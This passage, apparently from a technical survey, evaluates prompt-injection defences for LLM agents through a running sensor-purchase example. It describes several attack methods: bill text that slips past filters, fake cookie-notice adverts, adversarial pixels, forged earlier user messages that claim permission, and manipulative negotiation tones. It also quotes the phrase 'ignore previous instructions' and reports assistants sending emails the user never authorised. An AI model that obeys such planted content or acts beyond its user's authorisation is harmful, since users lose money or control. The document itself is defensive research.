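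| Defence | Attack success, fully specified (%) | Attack success, parameters open (%) | Attack success, action open (%) | Tasks completed without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 60.5 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| PIGuard | 17.3 | 31.1 | 54.2 | 43.9 |
| ProtectAI | 3.9 | 18.5 | 45.8 | 47.4 |
| DataFilter | 20.5 | 38.2 | 54.2 | 64.9 |
| Progent | 3.1 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 63.2 |
| DRIFT | 3.9 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 49.1 |
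| ROPE | 3.1 | 4.6 | 8.3 | 59.6 |

Without a defence, attacks succeeded more than twice as often on the action-open tasks as on the fully specified ones. The same order appeared on three of the other four models, though usually at lower rates. On GPT-5.4-mini, the three figures were 3.9%, 8.8% and 33.3%. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted nearly every attack, including all of those on its action-open tasks.

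The filters lowered the rates but did not change their order. PIGuard had blocked all of AgentDojo's standard, fixed attacks, and one of the banking tasks shows how the new attacks got past it. The user asks the agent to pay a bill. In the standard attack, the bill contains a message addressed to the AI assistant, and PIGuard deletes nearly all of it. In the new attack, the text looks like part of an ordinary bill, listing a one-cent verification fee and saying that the payee's account has changed. PIGuard found no instruction to delete, and the agent paid the attacker. The sensor seller's remark that the purchasing department has approved the terms could pass the same filter, because it contains no instruction either.

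The defences that restrict actions did far better. Ma and colleagues report that on their three main models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), attacks on Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time in every group. On another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, attacks on Progent succeeded in 5 of the 24 action-open cases (20.8%). Ma and colleagues do not break down CaMeL's results by group, but the overall success rate of attacks on it was between 0% and 1.8% on all five models.

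These results are consistent with the argument that isolation can't protect a decision that depends on outside content. On many of the action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT in effect refused the task by allowing the agent only to read. A request to do everything on a to-do list specifies only the page to open, so a policy or plan based on the request may include no payments or messages. An injected payment then fails, but so does a payment that the user's own list calls for.

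The last column of the table barely reflects this drawback. Only four of the 57 tasks are action-open, so an agent that failed all of them would lose at most 7 percentage points. One of the four requires only reading a web page, which an agent limited to reading can do. The small losses for Progent and ROPE are therefore weak evidence that either can handle tasks in which the content determines the action. DRIFT lost more, about 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL lost the most on GPT-4o-mini, where it completed 26.3% of the tasks.

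The study has other limits. The action-open group has only 24 attack cases, so one case moves its percentage by about four points. Ma and colleagues give no margins of error, and they concede that others might sort some tasks differently. Four of the six researchers helped develop ROPE.

The grouping also doesn't isolate decisions like the sensor purchase. In one travel task, the user asks the agent to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. Ma and colleagues place it among the tasks with open parameters because the user names the action. But whether the agent should book at all depends on the rating, so the task is data-dependent by Costa and colleagues' definition. And because the benchmark counts an attack only if it produces the attacker's chosen action, it can't measure how often an agent chooses badly between two actions the user has allowed.

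### What open-ended tasks cost the defences

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows the drawback more clearly, because every task in its benchmark requires the agent to adapt its plan along the way. The 60 tasks involve shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily errands. In each one, the agent has to follow at least one helpful instruction found in outside content. For example, a bank holds any payment above $500 until the agent enters a one-time password from an email. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

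CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks on any of the twelve models Li and colleagues tried. No attack on it succeeded on the four models for which they report attack results. Other defences that limit the agent's actions also greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on three of the models when there was no attack.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
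|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 51.7 | 60.0 |
| Tool Filter | 8.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 |

Li and colleagues trace most of these losses to decisions made too early. Tool Filter has the model start by discarding every tool that the request doesn't seem to need, but some of those tools turn out to be necessary. CaMeL can't revise its program once it is running. DRIFT also starts from a plan, but it can approve some departures from it, which may be why it kept more of the agent's performance. Progent instead had trouble setting the right permissions for a larger collection of tools, and its mistakes built up until it had blocked almost everything useful.

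Filters did no better. With ProtectAI, the agent completed at most one task in 60, because the filter couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Meta SecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions, offered the best balance, with 55% of tasks completed and 9% of attacks successful. But that test used a fixed attack, and Meta SecAlign is among the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks.

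CaMeL's score of zero overstates the limits of planning in advance. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own tests on these tasks because it needs extensive policies written for each setting. A planner given the bank's rules could include a branch for the one-time password, and developers could label the bank's own messages as trusted. Because the agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, Li and colleagues also instructed them to finish every task without asking, which removed one of the four choices open to a designer.

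These remedies don't work for the sensor purchase. The bank has no reason to mislead its customer about the password, but the seller profits if the agent accepts a bad offer. Labelling the seller's messages as trusted would remove the protection the labels provide.

ROPE's results on the same 60 tasks are more encouraging. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of them with ROPE and 46.7% without it, while their adaptive attacks on ROPE succeeded only 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. So a defence can leave an agent fairly free to adapt and still stop most attempts to divert it. But ROPE checks the source of an action's sensitive arguments. In the sensor purchase, the user has supplied the seller's name, the quantity and the limit, so the order would pass even if a misleading message had persuaded the agent to place it,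 and the message's influence over the choice of supplier would go unmarked.

### Are most useful tasks data-independent?

A defender of isolation could reply that tasks like the sensor purchase are uncommon. If most tasks people want agents to do are data-independent, or can be made so with a little redesign, the guarantee covers most of the tasks that matter.

AgentDojo gives this reply some support. Costa and colleagues classified all 97 of its tasks and found that 20 were data-dependent. These made up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks. Li and colleagues use a narrower test, which counts a task only if the agent can't work out its steps from the request, and find just six.

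By either count, the guarantee covers most of the tasks, so the reply is strong for routine office work. It is weaker for banking, where a wrong action costs money directly. The counts are also based on tasks that researchers wrote for a benchmark, so they are little evidence of how people use agents. Ma and colleagues believe that typical requests leave details open, and Li and colleagues believe that open-ended tasks are becoming more common, but neither group provides usage data to support this.

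The other half of the reply is that developers can redesign a data-dependent task. They could split the sensor purchase into two tasks. In the first, the agent summarises the new seller's offer and sends the summary to the user. In the second, the user tells the agent which supplier to order from. Each task is data-independent, so CaMeL or FIDES could protect the agent's actions in both. But the user must then choose the supplier based on a summary that depends on what the seller wrote.

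Developers could instead move the comparison into a tool. The plan would then contain a single call, `order_cheapest(offers)`, which compares the prices in ordinary code and orders from the cheaper supplier. The agent makes the same call whatever the offers contain, so the task now meets the definition of data independence. This helps, because a remark about other buyers can't affect a comparison of two prices. But the seller can still win the order by naming a low price, even if the sensors are bad. The list of offers also keeps its untrusted label, so the developers still have to decide whether a purchase may depend on it.

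## Passing a restricted answer out of the quarantined model

Designers who want the agent to act on the seller's offer usually choose endorsement. They restrict the quarantined model's answer to a yes or no, one of a few listed options, or a number, and let that answer direct the agent.

### Endorsement by type in FIDES

Costa and colleagues include this step in FIDES. When the planner queries the quarantined model about a hidden variable, it also specifies a schema, the form the answer must take. The software running the model enforces the schema through constrained decoding. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software rules out any token that would break the schema. If the schema allows only "true" and "false", the model must return one of the two, even if a hidden line in the message has taken it over completely. A prompt that only requested a yes or no would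 be weaker, because the same hidden line could make the model write a paragraph.

FIDES then adds the answer's type to its label. It orders types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A bool is true or false, an enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. Leaving secrecy aside, a yes or no based on the seller's message gets the label (U, bool), and a free-text answer gets (U, string), where U means the answer came from untrusted content. A policy can allow a purchase that relies on the bool and refuse one that relies on the string.

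In Costa and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner has the quarantined model answer true or false, and reads the answer. If the answer is true, the planner has the quarantined model store the meeting details in a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading. The one-bit limit therefore applies only to whether the event is created. Whoever wrote the email still supplies the date and the list of participants.

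With an enum, the quarantined model could choose whether to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward an email. Restricted answers therefore make data-dependent tasks possible when the next step can be chosen from known options. They don't help when the content has to supply the steps themselves, as with a to-do list whose items nobody anticipated.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks their rule that the planner should act only on trusted inputs. They suggest relaxing the rule because a true or false on its own is unlikely to deliver a prompt injection. Their experiments don't test that suggestion. They ran FIDES on AgentDojo without constrained decoding because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it. The score of zero successful attacks therefore doesn't show whether restricted answers are safe.

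They also mention a looser kind of endorsement, in which the system relabels a document as trusted if a classifier finds no injection in it. They warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. Nasr and colleagues' results against classifiers support this warning.

### When endorsement is safe

Programming-language researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. They distinguish endorsement from declassification, the deliberate release of secret information. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) points out that a program that allows either one no longer has non-interference, and asks what guarantee could replace it.

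One answer is robust declassification, a condition that Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed. It lets a program release secrets only if an attacker can't influence what it releases or whether it does so. More formally, if one attack fails to reveal a secret, no other attack may reveal it. In the sensor purchase, any reply to the seller reveals something, because turning down $11.50 suggests that the buyer has a better quote. Robust declassification would allow that reply, as long as the seller's message couldn't get the agent to send the known supplier's quote instead.

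But the seller's price has to influence the reply. According to *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021), earlier definitions of robust declassification ruled out endorsement altogether. The paper's definition allows some endorsement, but it doesn't cover programs that endorse a value an attacker may have influenced and then declassify it. A password checker does this when it accepts a stranger's guess, compares it with the secret password and reveals whether they match.

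Cecchetti and colleagues therefore add a condition called transparent endorsement, under which a program may not endorse information that its provider couldn't have seen. They show why it is needed with a sealed-bid auction. Alice submits a bid that Bob can't read, but under the earlier rules he can still submit a bid defined as hers plus one. The auctioneer endorses both bids and opens them, and Bob wins without knowing Alice's price. Transparent endorsement prevents this because Bob's bid depends on something he couldn't see. Cecchetti and colleagues call the two conditions together nonmalleable information flow, and they prove that their programming language enforces it.

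The same trick could work on the sensor agent. Suppose the quarantined model reads the seller's message and the known supplier's $11 quote, which the seller has never seen, and returns the seller's price. The seller writes that it will charge one cent less than the buyer's best alternative, without naming a price. The model returns $10.99, and the system endorses a figure that the seller couldn't have named. The user pays $295 more than under the $10.40 offer.

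Under transparent endorsement, a better design would have the quarantined model read only the message and return the price stated there. The system would endorse that number, and ordinary code would compare it with $11. The earlier plan for this purchase instead has the quarantined model judge whether the offer is "better than $11 each". That answer depends on a quote the seller can't see, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid endorsing it.

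Neither condition requires the endorsed value to be true. A seller who asks $10.40 for worthless sensors knows its own price, so the price passes. The theory guarantees that the seller chose its input without using the buyer's secrets, but not that the buyer should believe it.

### How much information a restricted answer carries

If the schema allows n different answers, one answer can carry at most log₂(n) bits. The table gives this limit for several schemas for the sensor purchase. For comparison, the last row gives the limit for 100 tokens of free text from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

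| What the quarantined model may return | Possible answers | Maximum bits per message |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Accept, counter or decline | 3 | 1.58 |
| One supplier from a list of 20 | 20 | 4.32 |
| A price from $0 to $12 in whole cents | 1,201 | 10.23 |
| 100 tokens of free text | 100,000¹⁰⁰ | 1,661 |

These are upper limits, and an answer carries less information if some options are much more likely than others. A price can carry much less information than free text, which is why restricting the answer works so well against injected instructions. An attacker can't use a price to pass on a request to email the supplier contracts to an outside address.

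The limits apply to each message, and an exchange may contain many messages. Ten rounds of accept, counter or decline can carry up to 15.8 bits, enough to pick out one of 59,049 sequences. Foerster and colleagues faced the same problem when adapting FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner had to read yes-or-no answers to choose its next step. They note that a planner could learn everything in a hidden variable by asking enough questions about it. They therefore limited the agent to 15 screen actions, 70 function calls in total and five uses of any one variable.

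### Why bits do not measure harm

One bit is enough for the agent to accept the sensor offer, or to accept a contract that would bankrupt the company. The number of possible answers limits how many branches the seller can choose between, but the damage depends on what the agent does in those branches.

A better bound assumes that the seller can get any answer it wants from the quarantined model. Let A be the set of permitted answers, and let L(a) be the largest loss that could follow from the branch that answer a selects. The user's exposure is then

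worst loss = max L(a), taken over all a in A

In the earlier plan for the sensors, a "no" costs the user at most $300, the amount a genuine offer would have saved. A "yes" places an order with the new seller for up to $6,000. If the seller charges the full amount and delivers worthless sensors, the user loses all of it and still has to buy from the known supplier. A channel that carries only one bit can therefore cost the user up to $6,000.

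Now suppose the quarantined model returns a price instead. Ordinary code orders from the new seller only if the price is below $11, and authorises no more than 500 times that price. The channel's capacity rises from 1 bit to about 10.2 bits, but the worst loss falls to $5,495 because the highest qualifying price is $10.99. Ranking answers only by capacity would favour the yes-or-no version, which exposes the user to a larger possible loss.

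A small increase in capacity can also be very costly. If the agent could sign a five-year supply contract as well as accept or decline, the answer would carry 1.58 bits instead of 1, and the added option could cost far more than the other two.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it ignores how often a seller would succeed in getting a false answer, which might be rare with a good quarantined model. But unlike a success rate measured in tests, the bound holds even if a seller finds an attack that nobody has tried, provided the software limits each branch as the calculation assumes.

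### Branch steering in computer-use agents

Branch steering means falsifying what an agent observes so that it takes a harmful branch that its own trusted plan allows. Foerster and colleagues introduced the term in their work on computer-use agents, which look at the screen, click and type. These agents are a hard case because their plans depend on many small answers.

Their system, CaMeL-NOVA (Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action), applies CaMeL's design to this setting. The planner writes the whole program before the agent has looked at the screen. As the program runs, a quarantined model that can read images describes the screen. A function then compares the description with something the planner predicted, such as a visible cookie notice, and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The interpreter uses this answer to choose a branch. Another function finds an item on the screen and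 returns the coordinates to click.

The planner has no access to the screen, so its plan has to cover everything that might appear there. An average plan has about 40 branches, about 24 of which depend on what the quarantined model reports. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo have fewer than four branches. Roughly half of a plan consists of fallbacks that go unused in any given run.

Foerster and colleagues tested the system without policies on its data flow. A policy can sensibly restrict a tool that sends email, but clicks are harder to restrict because a click at given coordinates might close a notice or confirm a payment.

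#### Performance on OSWorld

According to the abstract, CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation. CaMeL-NOVA completed 62 of them when it had up to five attempts at each. It completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt, which is the more relevant figure for a user who needs a task done once.

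For UI-TARS, a much smaller model, Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA raised the completion rate from 24.4% to 29.0%. But the isolated agent had three attempts at each task, while the undefended agent had one. On first attempts at the 339 tasks that the benchmark can grade automatically, the isolated agent completed 51 and the undefended agent 60. This loss is surprisingly modest for a planner that never sees the screen.

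How the plan is written greatly affects how many tasks are completed. On 60 of the tasks, with three attempts each, CaMeL-NOVA completed 35, while a version without the observe-and-verify method completed 11.

#### The attacks and the two cross-checks

Foerster and colleagues built two kinds of attack, assuming that the attacker controls part of a web page, such as an advertisement, and can roughly predict the agent's plan.

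In the cookie attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan tells the agent to deal with such notices first, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Without a defence, this worked whenever the plan handled cookies in the usual way. A variant places the fake notice on a page that the agent visits later in the task.

The pixel attack uses an image that looks like noise to a person but changes what the quarantined model reports. In the demonstration, the user wanted a list of natural products on a medical website. The agent instead clicked on a particular drug's page, and the model gave a plausible reason for the choice. Foerster and colleagues give no success rate for this attack.

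The researchers tried two defences that use another model to check the quarantined model's answer. DOM Consistency compares the answer with the page's underlying structure. Multi-Modal Consensus adds an independent model that checks the answer against the screenshot. The table shows how often each defence raised an alarm. DOM Consistency was tested on a simple advertisement format. Multi-Modal Consensus was tested on a format that gives the advertiser more control and had already defeated DOM Consistency.

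| Defence | Cookie attacks flagged | False alarms on harmless tasks | False alarms on harmless Chrome tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOM Consistency | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 | 3 of 8 |
| Multi-Modal Consensus | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 | 3 of 8 |

The samples are small, but missing about half of the attacks while interrupting more than a third of harmless browsing tasks is a poor tradeoff. The pixel attack got past both checks even when the researchers accepted many more false alarms. Adding Multi-Modal Consensus also raised token use to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL-NOVA alone.

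A narrower question sometimes helped more. Some cookie attacks failed because the plan's question specified a button, which an advertiser can't create in the simple format. Foerster and colleagues suggest that future defences restrict questions this way.

Sending an agent to the wrong website is one of an attacker's easier goals, because it takes a single false answer during a routine step. Foerster and colleagues expect a fraudulent money transfer to be much harder. The user's task must already involve a transfer, the agent must be logged in, and the attacker must falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the recipient's details and the location of the confirm button. The agent still cannot take actions missing from the plan.

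This ranking is less reassuring for the sensor purchase. The plan already includes an order to the new seller, and the user has authorised the payment. The seller would receive that payment, so it needs to falsify only one answer.

### Limits on each branch in COBRA

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) propose limiting what each branch may do instead of trying to detect false observations. Their system, COBRA, keeps the isolated planner and the quarantined model. After writing its program, the planner makes another pass, still without seeing any outside content, and attaches constraints to every branch. The constraints specify which sites and tools the branch may use and which values it may send.

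During a run, COBRA works as follows:

1. The quarantined model reports an observation in a fixed type, such as a number or a date, or says that it can't see the information. COBRA retries malformed answers and stops with an error if they continue.
2. Ordinary code evaluates the condition and selects the branch.
3. COBRA fills in the branch's constraints with the values observed so far and adds any constraints from the branches that enclose it. When the branch ends, its permissions end too.
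4. Software at the network boundary checks each web request or tool call before letting it out.

The final check examines the request a click produces, which is far more informative than the click itself. In the sensor purchase, the branch for the new seller might allow only an order on that seller's site, for 500 units at no more than $10.99 each. If a misleading page led the agent to order 5,000 units, the request would fail the check.

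COBRA's check can restrict individual operations and their fields if the user has approved a description of the website's operations. Otherwise it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts, so an agent allowed to contact the seller's site could place any order there. Few websites publish such descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that generates them by exploring a site, and for 18 of 25 web tasks the descriptions covered every operation needed.

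#### Test results

Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark, STEER-Bench, with 101 tasks and 199 attack cases. No attack succeeded against COBRA. For comparison, they ran 74 of the cases on two other agents. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against one with an isolated planner but no constraints. The table breaks down the results for five kinds of attack.

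| What the attack tried to do | Ordinary agent (%) | Isolated planner only (%) | COBRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a value in an authorised request | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Redirect a request to another site or operation | 92 | 88 | 0 |
| Supply a value that should come from a trusted source | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Use permissions left over from an earlier branch | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Add an action outside the plan | 89 | 89 | 0 |

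COBRA wrongly blocked a legitimate action in four of 138 harmless cases, and it kept 97% of the performance of an agent that had only an isolated planner. When the researchers switched off the component that each group of attacks targeted, attacks succeeded 87.6% of the time on average, so the protection clearly came from the constraints.

The result of zero successful attacks means less than it seems to, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action violates the constraints in force at that moment. If the planner writes a loose constraint, any damage an attacker does within it isn't counted. The attacker also can't see the plan or adapt to it, whereas the attacker in the earlier study could roughly predict it.

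One of the comparison figures is also hard to explain. Attacks that tried to add an action outside the plan succeeded 89% of the time against the agent with an isolated planner, even though such a planner should make this impossible. That figure comes from only nine cases, and the same design blocked all 51 attacks that the researchers took from another benchmark, OS-Harm.

Tests on other researchers' benchmarks are more informative, because they include attacks that COBRA can't stop. Across four of these benchmarks, 1,259 of 1,312 attacks fell within COBRA's threat model, and it blocked them all. On WASP, which tests agents on websites, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded when COBRA had no description of the sites, and none did when it had one. COBRA can't check two further attacks, because they changed only the meaning of free text in a permitted request.

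COBRA's effect on ordinary work depends on the models. On 361 computer tasks with up to five attempts each, COBRA completed 36.8% with GPT-5 as planner and UI-TARS reading the screen, compared with 23.5% for UI-TARS alone. Much of that gain probably comes from adding a stronger model. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8%, compared with 51.0% for the same model without isolation. Merging five candidate plans into one before the run recovered part of the loss, raising first-attempt successes with GPT-5 and UI-TARS from 78 tasks to 105.

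#### What COBRA cannot check

Zingrillo and colleagues define data-flow integrity as the property that untrusted data can't influence which authorised branch runs or set any security-critical value. An agent that decides on the seller's offer can't satisfy the first part, for the same reason it can't satisfy non-interference. COBRA enforces a weaker but more useful property, which allows an outside value to select a branch or fill in a detail if the result stays within the constraints.

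They describe several cases that even these constraints don't cover. Some requests omit the value that matters. For example, a checkout request may contain only product codes, while the total appears on the screen, where the quarantined model might mistake a price in an advertisement for the shop's. A server can also do something harmful in response to a valid call. In 13 of the 1,223 cases in one benchmark, the honest and malicious calls were identical. COBRA's checks also don't cover email sent through a desktop program or changes to local files.

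Free-form content is the most serious gap in COBRA's protection of the sensor purchase. Zingrillo and colleagues give the example of two comments sent to the same address on a website, one offensive and the other not. COBRA can check where a comment goes, but not what it means. Nor can it check the seller's statement that the sensors meet the required standard. An order for 500 genuine sensors at $10.40 and an order for 500 worthless ones at the same price produce the same request, so COBRA would allow both.

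## Manipulation that contains no instruction

If no check can distinguish an order for good sensors from an order for worthless ones, whether the user wastes money depends on how the agent judges the offer. A seller can influence that judgement with ordinary sentences that contain no instructions. The table lists five ways to do this, each with the matching part of the seller's message.

| Tactic | In the seller's message | Why separating instructions from data leaves it in place |
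|---|---|---|
| State a false fact | The sensors meet the required standard | The agent needs the description as data, and a false description has the same form as a true one |
| Claim an authority or approval | The purchasing department has approved the terms | The remark reports a past event and doesn't order the agent to act |
| Select and frame true facts | The seller names a low price and doesn't mention refunds | A defence can't block information that the seller left out |
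| Anchor on a price | $10.40 is the first price in the exchange | The agent has to read the price to do its job |
| Apply pressure | Other buyers are waiting | If true, this is a good reason to decide quickly |

One remark can both state a false fact and apply pressure, as the seller's does if the other buyers don't exist. But the last three tactics can work even when every word is true, so checking the facts would not be enough to stop them. None of the five has to add an action to the agent's plan, which already includes the order the seller wants.

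### Emails that claim permission

Claimed approval is the tactic that has been tested in the most detail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair are identical except for one clause. In one pair, a colleague in the contracts department sends a draft supplier agreement. In the first version, the colleague adds that company rules have pre-authorised the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements. In the second, the colleague adds only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains the usual wording of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions".

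The researchers first tested whether two of Meta's injection classifiers could tell the versions apart. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random email with the false claim higher than a random email without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. These scores are unsurprising, since a classifier that receives only the email can't determine what the user has authorised, but they show that adding such a classifier would give little protection against this tactic.

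Next, the researchers gave the emails to an assistant that could send replies. In half of the tests the user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. In the other half the user had asked for replies. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the assistant sent an email.

| Model | Summary requested, neutral email | Summary requested, claimed approval | Replies requested, neutral email | Replies requested, claimed approval |
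|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8 | 54.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 85.1 | 88.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

Meta SecAlign, the same Llama model with added training against injections, sent unauthorised emails far more often than the original. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught it to resist only the typical patterns of an injection. When they asked both models to summarise emails containing 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent anything, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections as suspicious and SecAlign only 54.6%.

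In the paired emails, the false claim raised the rate of unauthorised sending by only 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign. Both models mostly failed by replying to an email when the user had asked only for a summary, and they did this almost as often when the email was honest.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain such failures with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum developed. According to this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on a piece of information depends on the norms of the setting. A patient's diagnosis may go to the patient's doctor but not to an employer. Each norm specifies five things:

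- who sends the information
- who receives it
- whom it is about
- what kind of information it is
- under what conditions it may pass, such as with consent

The paper extends the theory from sharing information to taking actions. Before an agent acts on a request, it should work out who made the request, whom the action affects and who authorised it. It must then judge whether the action is legitimate. An attacker can interfere with the first step by supplying a false answer, such as a forged consent, or with the second by arguing that the action is in the user's interest.

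In the test of the first kind of attack, the attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote emails to an assistant that ran on the same model and had no permission to send anything. After each failed attempt, the attacker revised the email using a judge model's report on whether the assistant had treated the claimed permission as the user's own words or as the sender's assertion. The attacker had three separate runs of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails.

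The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the thread. In one scenario, the original email claimed that a manager had cleared the assistant to act, and the assistant recognised that this was unverified. After the attacker moved the permission into a forged message from the user, the assistant wrote that the user had "explicitly stated" it. Another method was to date the forged message after an existing restriction, so that it seemed to replace the restriction.

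The best of these emails also worked on other models without further changes. They succeeded 92.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

These conditions favoured the attacker. It could make up to 45 attempts per scenario and had the assistant's system prompt, which told the assistant not to ask the user before sending. The attacker's instructions recommended the forged thread, which probably helps explain why its first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases. Still, the attacker succeeded in almost every scenario once it could revise the emails, even though the same assistant had resisted nearly all of the original ones.

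For the second kind of attack, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the attacker to rely only on arguments, such as the harm a delay would cause, and not to invent quotations or earlier agreements. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, but the researchers don't treat this as a firm measurement because the attacker often broke its rules, and some of the successful emails still claimed that the user had agreed.

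The second test is closer to the sensor purchase. The email assistant had no permission to reply, so the attacker had to forge permission. A seller doesn't need to do that, because the user has sent the agent to buy sensors and sellers are supposed to quote prices. Only the remark about the purchasing department resembles the paired emails, and the seller could leave it out. The 96.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a seller could get a bad offer accepted. The results for argument alone are more relevant, but they are less reliable and differ greatly between the two models.

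### Pressure and tone in price negotiations

Price-haggling experiments come closer still, because the agent's job is to deal with the counterpart. But their results are easy to misread, since an agent that pays too much may have given in to a tactic or may bargain badly with everyone. Telling the two apart requires comparing how the same agent does against a neutral counterpart and against a manipulative one.

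Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, provide figures for such a comparison. Their buyers negotiated over 128 real products, four times each, with a language model playing the seller. If the two sides agreed on a price P, the buyer's score was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the lowest price the seller can accept. Suppose the sensor seller could go as low as $9. An agent with a budget of $12 that agreed to $10.40 would score (12 − 10.40) / (12 − 9), or about 0.53. Ending without a deal scores 0, and offering more than the budget scores −1.

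The researchers first gave the seller neutral instructions and then three hostile personas. The begging seller pleads for a higher price, the insulting seller uses threats and harsh language, and the unyielding seller refuses nearly every offer. The table shows the average scores, including those of a small model, Qwen3-30B, before and after the researchers trained it to negotiate.

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
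|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.354 | 0.345 | 0.089 | −0.019 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.067 | −0.069 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 0.283 | 0.073 | −0.019 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores against the begging seller to "artificial empathy". But GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scored only 0.022 lower against that seller than against the neutral one, so most of its shortfall came from weak bargaining.

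Insults had a much larger effect, lowering the same model's score by 0.276. Manipulation may explain some of that drop, but a seller told to be aggressive may also have conceded less, which would hurt even a buyer that ignored the insults. The effect of the unyielding seller is even harder to attribute to manipulation, because a sensible buyer often walks away from a seller that refuses nearly everything, and so scores 0.

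*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) solved this problem by making the counterpart a program. Fixed rules determine its prices and when it accepts or walks away, and a language model only puts each decision into words. The tone of a message therefore can't change the price that comes with it. Thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each took part in 1,800 negotiations.

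The counterpart's tone reflected its real stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) in some negotiations and revealed little about it in matched ones. All 13 models did worse when the tone was informative, even though honest clues about the other side should help a negotiator. The loss ranged from 0.9% of the available gain for GPT-5.4 to 6.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically clear for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think warm messages led the agents to concede too much, while threatening ones made their bargaining brittle.

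These losses were small compared with those from weak bargaining. Claude Opus 4.7 captured 66% of the available gain and GPT-5.5 captured 61%, or about 73% and 67% of what a calculated best strategy would have achieved. The effect of tone shrank for all eleven models retested with prices from real Amazon products, probably because a product's usual price gave the agents a firmer reference point. When no price could suit both sides, 12 of the 13 models never made a deal. Tone can therefore lead recent models to lose their users money, but it rarely pushes them into a deal that breaks their own limit.

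Tone may do more damage when a counterpart has tuned it for effect. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) evolved emotional strategies for buyers. Each strategy is a set of probabilities for moving between seven emotional states, such as anger, sadness and happiness, each turn. The buyer's prompt states the current emotion, for instance "You feel angry". The researchers scored the strategies in simulated negotiations, then kept, recombined and altered the best ones to make the next generation.

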